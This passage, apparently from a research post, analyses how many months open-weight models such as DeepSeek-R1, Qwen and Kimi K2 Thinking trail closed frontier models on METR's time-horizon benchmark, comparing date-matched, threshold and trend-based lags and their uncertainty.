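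After more training, DeepSeek's V3-0324 had a horizon 25% longer than V3's, and R1-0528 had one 16% longer than R1's. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty, and DeepSeek may not have aimed the training at tasks like METR's.

Little is public about how METR elicited Kimi K2 Thinking's capabilities, but it can't have had long to do so, because it published the score 13 days after the model's release and a full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

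Most closed models in the original study also received only minor adjustments, so brief elicitation is not unique to open-weight models. But the closed models had other advantages. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI confirmed that it had shared with METR any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR had no such help with DeepSeek or Qwen. METR had also built the Triframe scaffold for OpenAI's o1-preview, although it thinks the scaffold suits reasoning models in general.

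### Scaffolds

Many people suspect that METR's scaffolds hold models back, because developers have put so much work into programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two closed models. METR had already run Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts and then sees the result, and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the resulting time horizons across bootstrap samples.

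Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with METR's general-purpose scaffolds in 50.7% of the samples, which is about what chance would produce. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and there was no sign that METR's scaffolds had put these models at a disadvantage.

Judging from the records, the developers' tools may not have helped because people usually use them interactively and correct the agent as it works, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed only a limited number of queries, it used most of them in an automated script that did not print the answers.

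These tests did not include an open-weight model, and V3's improvement in Triframe shows that the choice of scaffold can matter more for some models than for others. Among closed models, METR's preliminary measurements found that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR nevertheless used the same scaffold for all six open-weight models in June 2025. It had known since February that Triframe was better than Modular, at least for V3.

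A poorly matched scaffold can greatly reduce a model's measured horizon. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold but less than one hour in Codex, even though OpenAI makes both the model and Codex. The comparison is rough because the two scaffolds did not run on exactly the same tasks. Still, the difference is about as large as the gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a scaffold that suited Kimi equally badly could in principle account for that whole gap. METR tries out scaffolds to avoid such a mismatch, and nothing suggests that one occurred, but the Claude Code and Codex tests can't rule it out for Kimi because they did not include it.

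### Token budgets

An agent that runs out of tokens fails even if it was close to a solution. To check whether the token limit is holding an agent back, METR plots its time horizon against the number of tokens used, counting runs still unfinished at each point as failures. If the curve is still rising at the limit, a larger budget would probably help. If it has levelled off, the agent has already solved nearly everything it is going to solve.

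For the June 2025 models, the curves suggested that only Qwen2.5-72B would benefit substantially from more tokens. According to a comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, apparently from METR's staff, METR originally chose the 2-million-token limit because it was high enough not to hold agents back, but this might no longer be true for newer models. R1 had four times that limit but wasted tokens by repeating itself in its chain of thought, and it couldn't cut its thinking short even when told that it was close to the limit.

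Closed models have received much larger token budgets, but the raw numbers overstate the advantage this gave them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use 32 million tokens per task, the most METR had ever allowed. It needed them partly because OpenAI's interface could not return several proposals for one request, so the scaffold used more tokens for each action. Beyond 5 million tokens, the extra budget made only a modest difference.

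The curve shows what an agent had finished by a given point under its actual limit, but an agent that knows it has more tokens might work differently from the start. METR tested this on Opus 4.5 in Claude Code because its curve had not clearly levelled off. METR raised the budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million and reran the whole test, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR did this only for a closed model, but together with the June curves, the result makes a shortage of tokens an unlikely explanation for the DeepSeek models' scores.

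Another way to use more tokens is to let a cheap model try the same task several times. *louismegatron's Shortform* first calculated from METR's curves that two attempts by a Chinese model would usually match one by a leading American model. The calculation assumed that attempts were independent, so a 30% chance of success would become 51% with two tries. After a reader objected, louismegatron looked at METR's results for individual tasks longer than an hour. Beyond a certain length, Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed, including on tasks where Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes succeeded.

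More attempts would not help much with those tasks. The pattern also makes occasional glitches at the host a less likely cause of Kimi's failures, since METR typically runs each task four to eight times and such glitches would probably not have affected every run. The host could still have a fault that affects every long run in the same way, such as handling very long conversations badly. METR would have to rerun the same tasks on a second host to find out.

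## Turning time horizons into a lag in months

A time horizon is a length of task, so researchers have to combine it with release dates to get a lag in months. They can do this in several ways, and the results can differ a lot. When DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, it was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier if matched to the first closed model that did as well. Counting doublings along METR's long-run trend gives a lag of as much as 10.6 months from the same test results.

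### Date matching

The simplest method gives the *date-matched lag*:

> date-matched lag = release date of the open-weight model − earliest release date of a closed model with a time horizon at least as long

The calculation needs a list of the closed models that set new records. These are the records since GPT-4 on TH1, METR's original task suite, from the data that METR published in June 2025:

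| Closed model | Release date | 50% horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | November 6, 2023 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 20, 2024 | 18.2 |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 22.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 22, 2024 | 29.0 |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | 39.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 54.2 |
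| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 92.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 came out on January 20, 2025, with a horizon of 26.9 minutes. The first model in the table to reach that level is the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since OpenAI's o1-preview falls short of it. Anthropic released that version 90 days before R1, so R1's lag is 3.0 months. R1-0528 has a horizon of 31.2 minutes, slightly longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so its counterpart is o1 and its lag is 174 days, or 5.7 months. Qwen2.5-72B has a horizon of only 5.2 minutes, a level GPT-4 had passed 18 months earlier.

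The same calculation works for all eight open-weight models that METR measured on TH1:

| Open-weight model | 50% horizon in minutes | First closed model at least as good | Date-matched lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 2.2 | GPT-4 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2 | GPT-4 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.5 | o1-preview | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 23.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 5.0 |
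| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 31.2 | o1 | 5.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 58 | o3 | 6.7 |

The lag fell sharply between Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, was shortest for R1 in January 2025, and was longer for every model after that.

Individual lags are sensitive to tiny differences in horizon, which can change which closed model counts as the match. DeepSeek-V3 has a horizon of 18.47 minutes, and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has one of 18.22. Because Claude is a quarter of a minute short, V3 is matched to o1-preview, which came out 12 weeks later. If V3 and Claude are counted as equal, V3's lag is 6.2 months instead of 3.4. If Qwen2.5-72B's horizon had been 12 seconds longer, it would have overtaken the original GPT-4. Its match would then have been the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and its lag would have dropped from 18.2 months to 10.4.

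In METR's recalculated TH1 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 56 minutes, two minutes less than Kimi K2 Thinking's. Treating the two horizons as equal lengthens Kimi's lag from 6.7 months to 8.4.

In its January post on the method's limitations, METR warned that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best. V3's horizon is only 1.4% longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so it is safer to describe V3 as three to six months behind than to pick either number, even before considering the two horizons' confidence intervals.

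Date matching also tends to underestimate the lag. The matching closed model is usually somewhat better than the open-weight one, so closed developers probably passed the open-weight model's level before they released the match. The problem is worst where METR tested few closed models. Qwen2-72B's match is GPT-4, which has more than twice its horizon. The previous record on TH1 was GPT-3.5's 36 seconds, so closed models could have passed Qwen2-72B's level at any point in the year before GPT-4 came out.

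### Fixed thresholds

Someone who needs a particular ability may care less about any one model than about how long it took for that ability to become downloadable. The *threshold lag* measures this. It starts from a fixed score, such as a time horizon of 20 minutes:

> threshold lag = date when an open-weight model first reaches the score − date when a closed model first reaches it

| Time horizon | First closed model | First open-weight model | Threshold lag in months |
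|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18.2 |
| 8 minutes | GPT-4, November 2023 version | DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 |
| 10 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 |
| 20 minutes | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| 30 minutes | o1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.7 |
| 40 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | gpt-oss-120b | 5.3 |
| 50 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.4 |
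| 60 minutes | o3 | None of the eight | More than 6.7 |

The measured lag depends heavily on the chosen threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was the first of these open-weight models to reach 8 minutes and also the first to reach 10, but the lag is 13.7 months at 8 minutes and 6.2 months at 10, because closed models passed 8 minutes in November 2023 and did not pass 10 until June 2024.

When an open-weight model sets a new open-weight record, its date-matched lag equals the threshold lag at its own score. The model also passes every threshold between the old record and the new one. Closed models reached those lower thresholds at the same time or earlier, so the date-matched lag is the shortest of the threshold lags the model ends. For example, V3 raised the open-weight record from 5.2 minutes to 18.5. The threshold lag was 21 months just above the old record and 3.4 months at V3's own score.

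An average of threshold lags will therefore usually be longer than an average of date-matched lags from the same data. Both averages are valid. Threshold lags measure how long people waited for open-weight models to reach various levels of ability, while date-matched lags measure the age of the closed models that the newest open-weight models match.

### Looking back and looking ahead

People usually ask about the lag because they want a *forward-looking* estimate of when anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed one. Date matching instead gives a *backward-looking* measure, the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model equals.

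The two questions can have different answers on the same day. When OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, the best open-weight model in METR's data was R1. Its closed counterpart, the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 176 days old, so the backward-looking lag was 5.8 months. The forward-looking lag was the time until an open-weight model matched o3's horizon of 92 minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking came out 204 days after o3 and reached only 58 minutes, so among the models METR tested, the forward-looking lag was more than 6.7 months, by an unknown amount.

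When a closed frontier model comes out, its forward-looking lag is still unknown because it depends on an open-weight release that hasn't happened yet, whereas the backward-looking lag depends only on past releases. Averaging the gaps that open-weight models have already closed would understate the forward-looking lag, because short gaps close first and the average would leave out those that are turning out to be long.

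Once an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one, the forward-looking and backward-looking lags are the same number, but they apply to different dates. R1 reached a 20-minute time horizon 4.3 months after o1-preview did. That was the forward-looking lag for September 2024, when o1-preview came out, and the backward-looking lag for January 2025, when R1 came out. Researchers who plot lags over time have to choose one of these dates. If they use the closed model's date, the most recent part of the chart will include only closed models that were matched quickly, and the lag will seem to be shrinking even if it isn't. Using the open-weight model's date avoids this.

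Forecasting the forward-looking lag requires assuming how fast open-weight models will improve, and the TH1 data support very different rates. The open-weight record doubled every 53 days from Qwen2.5-72B to DeepSeek-V3, but every 191 days from V3 to Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi was 0.7 doublings short of o3, so an open-weight model would have matched o3 in December 2025 at the faster rate and in March 2026 at the slower one. Each rate is based on only two models, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

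### Counting doublings

The *trend-based lag* uses the general speed of the closed frontier instead of the release date of a matching model. If the closed frontier's time horizon doubles every *D* days, it takes *D* days to go from 30 minutes to 60 and another *D* days to go from 60 to 120. The time it needs to get from the open-weight model's horizon to the closed leader's is then

> trend-based lag = D × log₂(closed horizon / open-weight horizon)

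The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two models' horizons is the number of doublings between them, and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the lag. When DeepSeek released R1-0528, the closed leader was o3, whose horizon was 2.96 times as long, a gap of 1.56 doublings. The lag is 10.6 months with a doubling time of 207 days, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. It is 8.5 months with 165 days, the TH1 estimate for models since 2023, and 5.6 months with 109 days, the estimate for models since 2024.

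We can choose between these estimates by comparing R1-0528's horizon of 31 minutes with that of the best closed model on the date each estimate implies. Counting back 10.6 months from o3's release leads to late May 2024, when GPT-4o led with 9 minutes. Counting back 8.5 months leads to the end of July 2024, when the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 18 minutes. Both are far below 31 minutes. Counting back 5.6 months leads to late October 2024, a few days after the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised the record to 29 minutes, which is close to R1-0528's horizon.

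The 207-day estimate works poorly here because it averages over six years, and the frontier was moving much faster by the end of that period. Between o1 and o3, the record rose by 1.23 doublings in 132 days, or one doubling every 107 days. A trend-based lag needs the doubling time for the period the gap covers, even though METR can estimate the long-run average more precisely.

The formula also counts back from the closed leader's release, not the open-weight model's. R1-0528 came out 42 days after o3, so with the 109-day doubling time it was about 7.0 months behind the trend on its own release day. Its date-matched lag is shorter, at 5.7 months, mostly because its match, o1, had a horizon 26% longer than R1-0528's. If the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had had a horizon two and a half minutes longer, it would have been the match, and the date-matched lag would have been 7.2 months.

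Trend-based lags do not jump in this way. If METR had found a horizon of 18.22 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 instead of 18.47, the same as the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, V3's date-matched lag would have grown by 84 days. Its trend-based lag behind o1, at 109 days per doubling, would have grown by two days. This makes trend-based lags useful when METR has tested few closed models near the open-weight model's level, but any error in the doubling time carries over directly to the lag.

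### Where the doubling times come from

METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares. The line's slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the time horizon takes to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a doubling time of 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% time horizons give 204 days.

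This interval is narrow compared with those of individual models, which often run from half the estimate to double it. The errors of different models are strongly correlated. If METR happens to pick unusually easy tasks of a given length, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line but hardly changes its slope. METR gives the example of GPT-2, whose true horizon could have been half a second or three seconds with little effect on the trend.

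The frontier's recent pace is much harder to estimate because any recent period contains few models. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024. It also found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend, which could mean that progress had sped up, but it reported low confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025 because only seven frontier models came from those years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. The two figures for 2024 differ by six weeks, although both come from METR's suite.

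In early 2026, METR published new estimates along with TH1.1, its enlarged task suite. The right-hand column of this table applies each of its estimates, and the original one, to the 1.56 doublings between R1-0528 and o3:

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time in days | R1-0528's trend-based lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 | 10.6 |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1 | 196 | 10.1 |
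| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 | 8.5 |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 | 6.7 |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 | 5.6 |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 | 4.6 |

The doubling time is shorter when the period starts later, and it is also shorter on the newer suite, TH1.1. That suite gave lower horizons for old models and higher ones for recent models, which makes the trend line steeper. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR retested fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

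The estimate for the whole period is 196 days with either suite, but this agreement is weak evidence about the early years because METR did not retest any model from before 2023 on TH1.1. Both calculations use the old TH1 scores for those models.

The lags in the TH1.1 rows are rough, because R1-0528's horizon comes from TH1. A consistent calculation would use the doubling time and both horizons from the same suite. On TH1.1, o3's horizon is 121 minutes instead of 94, and R1-0528's would probably differ too.

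METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is close to the TH1 figure for models since 2024, but it comes from different tasks and so does not confirm it. A model two doublings behind would trail by 7.2 months at this rate, and by 13.6 months at 207 days per doubling.

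The human task times can also affect the doubling time. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects, and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, half the doubling time it had found with 2024 models on its own tasks. METR suspects that the people who estimated the SWE-bench times underestimated how long the easiest tasks in particular take. This would make the horizons of weak models too short and the trend too steep. METR's own suite has a similar weakness in its longest tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more have measured human times. If the estimates for the rest are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

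### Why date matching depends only on the order of scores

Many criticisms of time horizons concern the unit, human time. Contractors take much longer than people who know the code, the geometric mean is shorter than the ordinary average, and doubling the human time does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. These problems affect a date-matched lag only if they change the order of the models.

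To see why, take any function *g* that always gives a larger number for a longer time horizon. It could convert minutes to hours, take the logarithm, or stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. For any closed and any open-weight model,

> g(closed horizon) ≥ g(open-weight horizon) exactly when closed horizon ≥ open-weight horizon

So the closed models that match the open-weight model on the new scale are the same ones that matched it in minutes. The lag is unchanged because it is measured from the release date of the earliest of them.

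The same holds for a threshold lag if the threshold is converted to the new scale, so that 20 minutes becomes *g*(20). But an average over evenly spaced thresholds depends on the scale, because the scale determines which thresholds are evenly spaced. Thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes are evenly spaced in minutes, while 5, 10, 20 and 40 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each lag is still correct, but the two averages include different lags. With the TH1 data, the first set averages 5.4 months and the second 8.5, because only the second includes the long wait for a 5-minute horizon.

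Date matching needs only the order of the scores, so if it gives a different lag on a multiple-choice test than in time horizons, the difference can't come from the choice of unit.

Trend-based lags lack this protection, but some changes to the horizons don't affect them. Multiplying every horizon by the same number changes neither the ratio between two models' horizons nor the doubling time. If METR had used ordinary averages and every horizon had come out 25% longer, all trend-based lags would have stayed the same. Multiplying the *logarithm* of every horizon by a constant doesn't affect the lags either, because it changes the gap between two models' log horizons and the slope of the trend by the same factor.

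An uneven change of scale does not cancel out. For example, someone might count the whole range from 2 to 30 minutes as a single doubling because AI models find those tasks about equally hard. For simplicity, this example estimates the speed of the trend from GPT-4 and o3 alone.

| Lag in months | In minutes | With 2 to 30 minutes as one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, trend-based, behind o1-preview | 12.8 | 6.0 |
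| R1-0528, trend-based, behind o3 | 9.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, date-matched | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| R1-0528, date-matched | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The new scale halves the trend-based lag between Qwen2.5-72B and o1-preview. Both are in the range it compresses, so the distance between them shrinks. The lag between R1-0528 and o3 nearly doubles because both are above that range, and the frontier now seems to take much longer to cover the distance between them.

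Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that METR's published horizons don't need a correction of this kind, even though they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. They also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After they shifted and stretched these abilities to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons, the two sets of numbers nearly coincided (R² = 0.996). Shifting and stretching the logarithms doesn't change a trend-based lag, so a lag calculated from abilities would be almost the same as one calculated from METR's horizons. METR's straight-line formula seems to have already smoothed over the flat range from 2 to 30 minutes, so squeezing the published horizons would correct for it a second time.

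Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons with a flexible curve, and their estimates differ from METR's mostly between 2 and 30 minutes. Five of the six DeepSeek and Qwen models fall in that range, so their trend-based lags could change considerably if METR adopted the new curve.

### What can change the order

The argument above applies to rescaling scores that have already been calculated. Calculating the scores differently can change the order of the models, and then date-matched lags change too.

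One such choice is the success rate. METR gives a formula for the time horizon at any success rate *p*:

> horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope of the model's curve, in natural logarithms. Because each model has its own slope, the ranking of two models can change with *p*. R1-0528 has an unusually flat curve, and its 80% horizon is only 3.8 minutes, which o1-preview had already passed in September 2024. Its date-matched lag is 5.7 months at a 50% success rate and 8.5 months at 80%. V3-0324's lag falls from 5.0 months to 3.6. Which DeepSeek model was closest to the frontier therefore depends on how reliable the agent needs to be.

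If all models shared one slope, as Nguyen and Fithian and METR's own comparison of curves recommend, the success rate would no longer matter. Something stronger would also be true. With a shared slope, and with every model attempting the same tasks, calculus shows that the best-fitting *h* for a model is the one at which

> sum of w × S = sum of w × p

where, for each task, *w* is its weight, *S* is the model's success rate and *p* is the success rate the curve predicts. The left side is just the model's weighted total of successes. The right side always rises when *h* rises. A model with more weighted successes therefore always gets a longer time horizon, whatever human times METR has assigned to the tasks. The human times would then have no effect at all on the order of the models, and so none on date-matched lags.

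METR's published horizons use a separate slope for each model, so the human times can still affect close comparisons. For example, DeepSeek-V3's 50% horizon is a quarter of a minute longer than that of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its average score on the suite is slightly lower, at 0.474 against 0.477. If these averages use the same weights as the curve, a shared slope would put Claude ahead and lengthen V3's lag from 3.4 months to 6.2. The other five DeepSeek and Qwen models would keep their current matches.

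### What the minutes are good for

Minutes are not needed to find a date-matched lag, but they are needed to work out what the lag means for a user's work. R1-0528 was 5.7 months behind, but a user would need the time horizons and slopes to estimate which jobs it would fail at. On tasks that take a skilled newcomer 31 minutes, METR's curves give R1-0528 a success rate of 50% and o3 one of 73%. On tasks of 92 minutes, the rates are 33% and 50%. A user who chose R1-0528 because it was downloadable could therefore expect roughly one more failure in every four to six such jobs than with o3.

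The same lag can also correspond to very different amounts of work. Suppose the closed frontier's time horizon doubles every 109 days and open-weight models are always six months behind. The best open-weight model's horizon is then always a little under a third of the closed leader's. When the leader's horizon is 92 minutes, the open-weight model's is 29 minutes, about an hour less. When the leader's is 16 hours, the open-weight model's is 5 hours, or 11 hours less.

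## How exact the lag in months is

DeepSeek-R1-0528's estimated time horizon of 31 minutes gives a date-matched lag of 5.7 months, but METR's 95% confidence interval for that horizon runs from 13 to 64 minutes. If the horizon were 13 minutes, the first closed model to do as well would be the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag would be 11.2 months. If it were 64 minutes, the first would be o3, and the lag would be 1.4 months.

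### From minutes to months

The next table does the same for all six DeepSeek and Qwen models. It treats the closed models' horizons as exact.

| Model | 95% interval in minutes | Lag at the top of the interval, in months | Lag at the estimate | Lag at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 0.7–4.7 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.2–10.8 | 3.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.8–34.7 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
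| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.7–50.6 | None | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 11.0–41.8 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 13.0–63.9 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 11.2 |

If DeepSeek-R1's true time horizon were at the top of its interval, it would have been ahead of every closed model on the day it came out, when the record was o1's 39 minutes.

Qwen2-72B has the widest interval of the six relative to its horizon, but its lag looks exact. Every horizon in that interval is matched to GPT-4, because METR tested no closed model between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A narrow range of lags can therefore result simply from a gap in the list of closed models.

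Within R1-0528's interval, only six date-matched lags are possible: 1.4, 3.1, 5.7, 7.2, 8.5 and 11.2 months. An 8% shorter horizon would raise the model's lag from 5.7 months to 7.2, and changes of that size are common. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, in its March 2026 analysis of modelling assumptions, most closed models' horizons moved by 5–10%, some up and some down.

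### Errors that the models share

The ranges in the table are too wide because they account for error in the open-weight model's horizon but assume that every closed model's is exact. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the errors are highly correlated between models, so most of the error affects both. If the horizons measured for R1-0528, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are all too long, the models may well still be in the correct order. The open-weight and closed models were also tested on the same tasks, since METR's June 2025 data file lists one version of the longer tasks and one of SWAA for all of them.

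The effect on a lag depends on how strong the correlation is. Let *s₁* and *s₂* be the standard errors of two models' horizons, measured in doublings, and *ρ* the correlation between the errors. The standard error of the gap between the models is then

> √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ × s₁ × s₂)

METR's intervals imply standard errors of about 0.59 doublings for R1-0528 and 0.48 for o3, if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The gap between the two models is 1.56 doublings. With a doubling time of 109 days, the trend-based lag is 5.6 months, and its 95% range is as follows:

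| Correlation between the errors | o3's horizon as a multiple of R1-0528's | Trend-based lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1–8.3 | 0.3–10.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.4–6.2 | 1.8–9.4 |
| 0.73 | 1.7–5.1 | 2.8–8.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.1–4.2 | 3.8–7.4 |

Even with no correlation at all, the range just excludes a tie between R1-0528 and o3.

The row for 0.73 may assume too high a correlation between the errors in two models' horizons. METR's paper reports an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete, but that figure is high partly because long tasks are hard for every model, which is the pattern the curve is supposed to capture and not an error. In a January 2026 post, METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that the error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller". If he meant smaller than those of a single model, the correlation is probably a little above 0.5, because at exactly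 0.5 the gap between two models with equal standard errors has that same standard error. R1-0528's trend-based lag behind o3 would then be between about two and nine months, not counting uncertainty in the doubling time.

The errors in two models' horizons can't be perfectly correlated. One model may always solve a task that another always fails, perhaps because of what each developer trained on. The horizons also depend most on tasks of different lengths, around half an hour for R1-0528 and around an hour and a half for o3. Models with similar horizons depend on more of the same tasks, so their errors should be more closely correlated. This is an advantage of date matching, which compares models with similar horizons.

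METR's summary was that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. R1-0528 has a lag of 5.7 to 8.5 months when measured against the closed-model records from September to December 2024, and the data hardly justify a more exact figure.

### A paired bootstrap

Nobody has to guess the correlation, because a *paired bootstrap* would account for it automatically. METR's bootstrap draws a new set of tasks for each model separately. That is fine for one model's interval, but it can't be used to compare two models, since R1-0528 might get an easy set of tasks in the same round in which o1 gets a hard one. A paired version would give every model the same tasks:

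1. Draw task families and tasks as METR already does, but use the same draw for every open-weight and closed model.
2. Draw from each model's own runs on those tasks and fit its curve again.
3. Work out the closed records again from the new horizons, find the first closed model that did at least as well as the open-weight one, and write down the lag.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the lags.

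For a trend-based lag, step 3 would instead fit the trend line to the new horizons and multiply the new doubling time by the new gap. Refitting the trend matters because a draw of tasks that widens the gap between two models will often make the trend steeper too, and the two effects on the lag partly cancel out.

A date-matched lag would cluster at a few values, because each draw would match the open-weight model to the release date of one closed model. Reporting how often each closed model was the match would be more useful, for example the percentage of draws that matched o1 and the percentage that matched the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some draws would put the open-weight model ahead of every earlier closed model, and the analyst would have to decide in advance whether to count these as a lag of zero.

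METR gives intervals for single models and for the trend, but no one seems to have published a paired interval for the lag of an open-weight model. Calculating one wouldn't be hard for anyone with METR's results for individual tasks, and it would add more value to the TH1 data than reporting any of the horizons to another decimal place.

The interval would still not account for errors that affect only the open models or only the closed ones. If a host served R1-0528 badly or the scaffold didn't suit the model, every draw would contain the same fault, so the interval would be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

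### Lags at an 80% success rate

At an 80% success rate, R1-0528 falls behind DeepSeek's older V3-0324, and its lag grows to 8.5 months. The other models' lags change less.

| Model | Date-matched lag at 50%, in months | Date-matched lag at 80%, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
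| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.7 | 8.4 |

Three of the eight lags are longer at 80%, one is shorter and four are the same. The three longer lags all belong to reasoning models, but gpt-oss-120b is also a reasoning model and its lag doesn't change.

R1-0528 and V3-0324 change places because R1-0528 has the flatter fitted curve, with a slope of 0.65 in natural logarithms against 0.94 for V3-0324. The curves cross at about 12 minutes, where both models succeed about 66% of the time. On a two-minute task, the curves predict a 91% chance of success for V3-0324 and 86% for R1-0528. On a one-hour task, they predict 29% and 39%. V3-0324 therefore has the longer time horizon at success rates above 66%, and R1-0528 has the longer one at lower rates.

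Whether the slopes really differ is much less certain. The top of R1-0528's interval is 4.9 times the bottom at a 50% success rate and 10.5 times at 80%. At 80%, V3-0324's whole interval lies inside R1-0528's. R1-0528's lag at 80% could therefore be anywhere from 3.1 to 18.7 months, a range that easily includes 5.7.

The suite also has few tasks near these 80% horizons, because most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. With so few tasks of two or three minutes, METR can't test well whether R1-0528 really fails on them more often than V3-0324, so the comparison relies on a curve fitted mostly to shorter and longer tasks.

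Two known biases matter less than they might seem to. METR estimates that noise in the human task times shortens 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, but for all models. The slope penalty that METR removed in March 2026 also shortened them. It grew with the square of the slope, so it affected steep curves like V3-0324's more and is unlikely to have produced R1-0528's flat curve. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. If he is right, nobody should use them to decide which jobs to hand to an agent, but a date-matched lag would still be valid provided the error was about the same for open-weight and closed models.

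In METR's comparison of curves, a single slope for all models predicted unseen results best, which suggests that much of the difference between individual slopes is noise. The 5.7-month estimate of the lag is therefore better evidence than the 8.5-month one. The longer estimate is better treated as a sign that R1-0528 may fail more easy tasks than its 50% horizon suggests, which someone could check with little effort by giving it a few hundred easy tasks.

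### Running the cheaper model twice

Letting a cheap open-weight model try each task twice seems to eliminate the lag. On a 92-minute task, two independent attempts would raise R1-0528's chance of success from 33% to 55%, above o3's 50%.

But attempts at the same task are not independent, as Kimi K2 Thinking's repeated failures on long tasks showed. Let *q* be the model's chance of success on one particular task. A second attempt makes a difference only if the first fails and the second succeeds, so

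> gain from a second attempt = average of q × (1 − q) over the tasks

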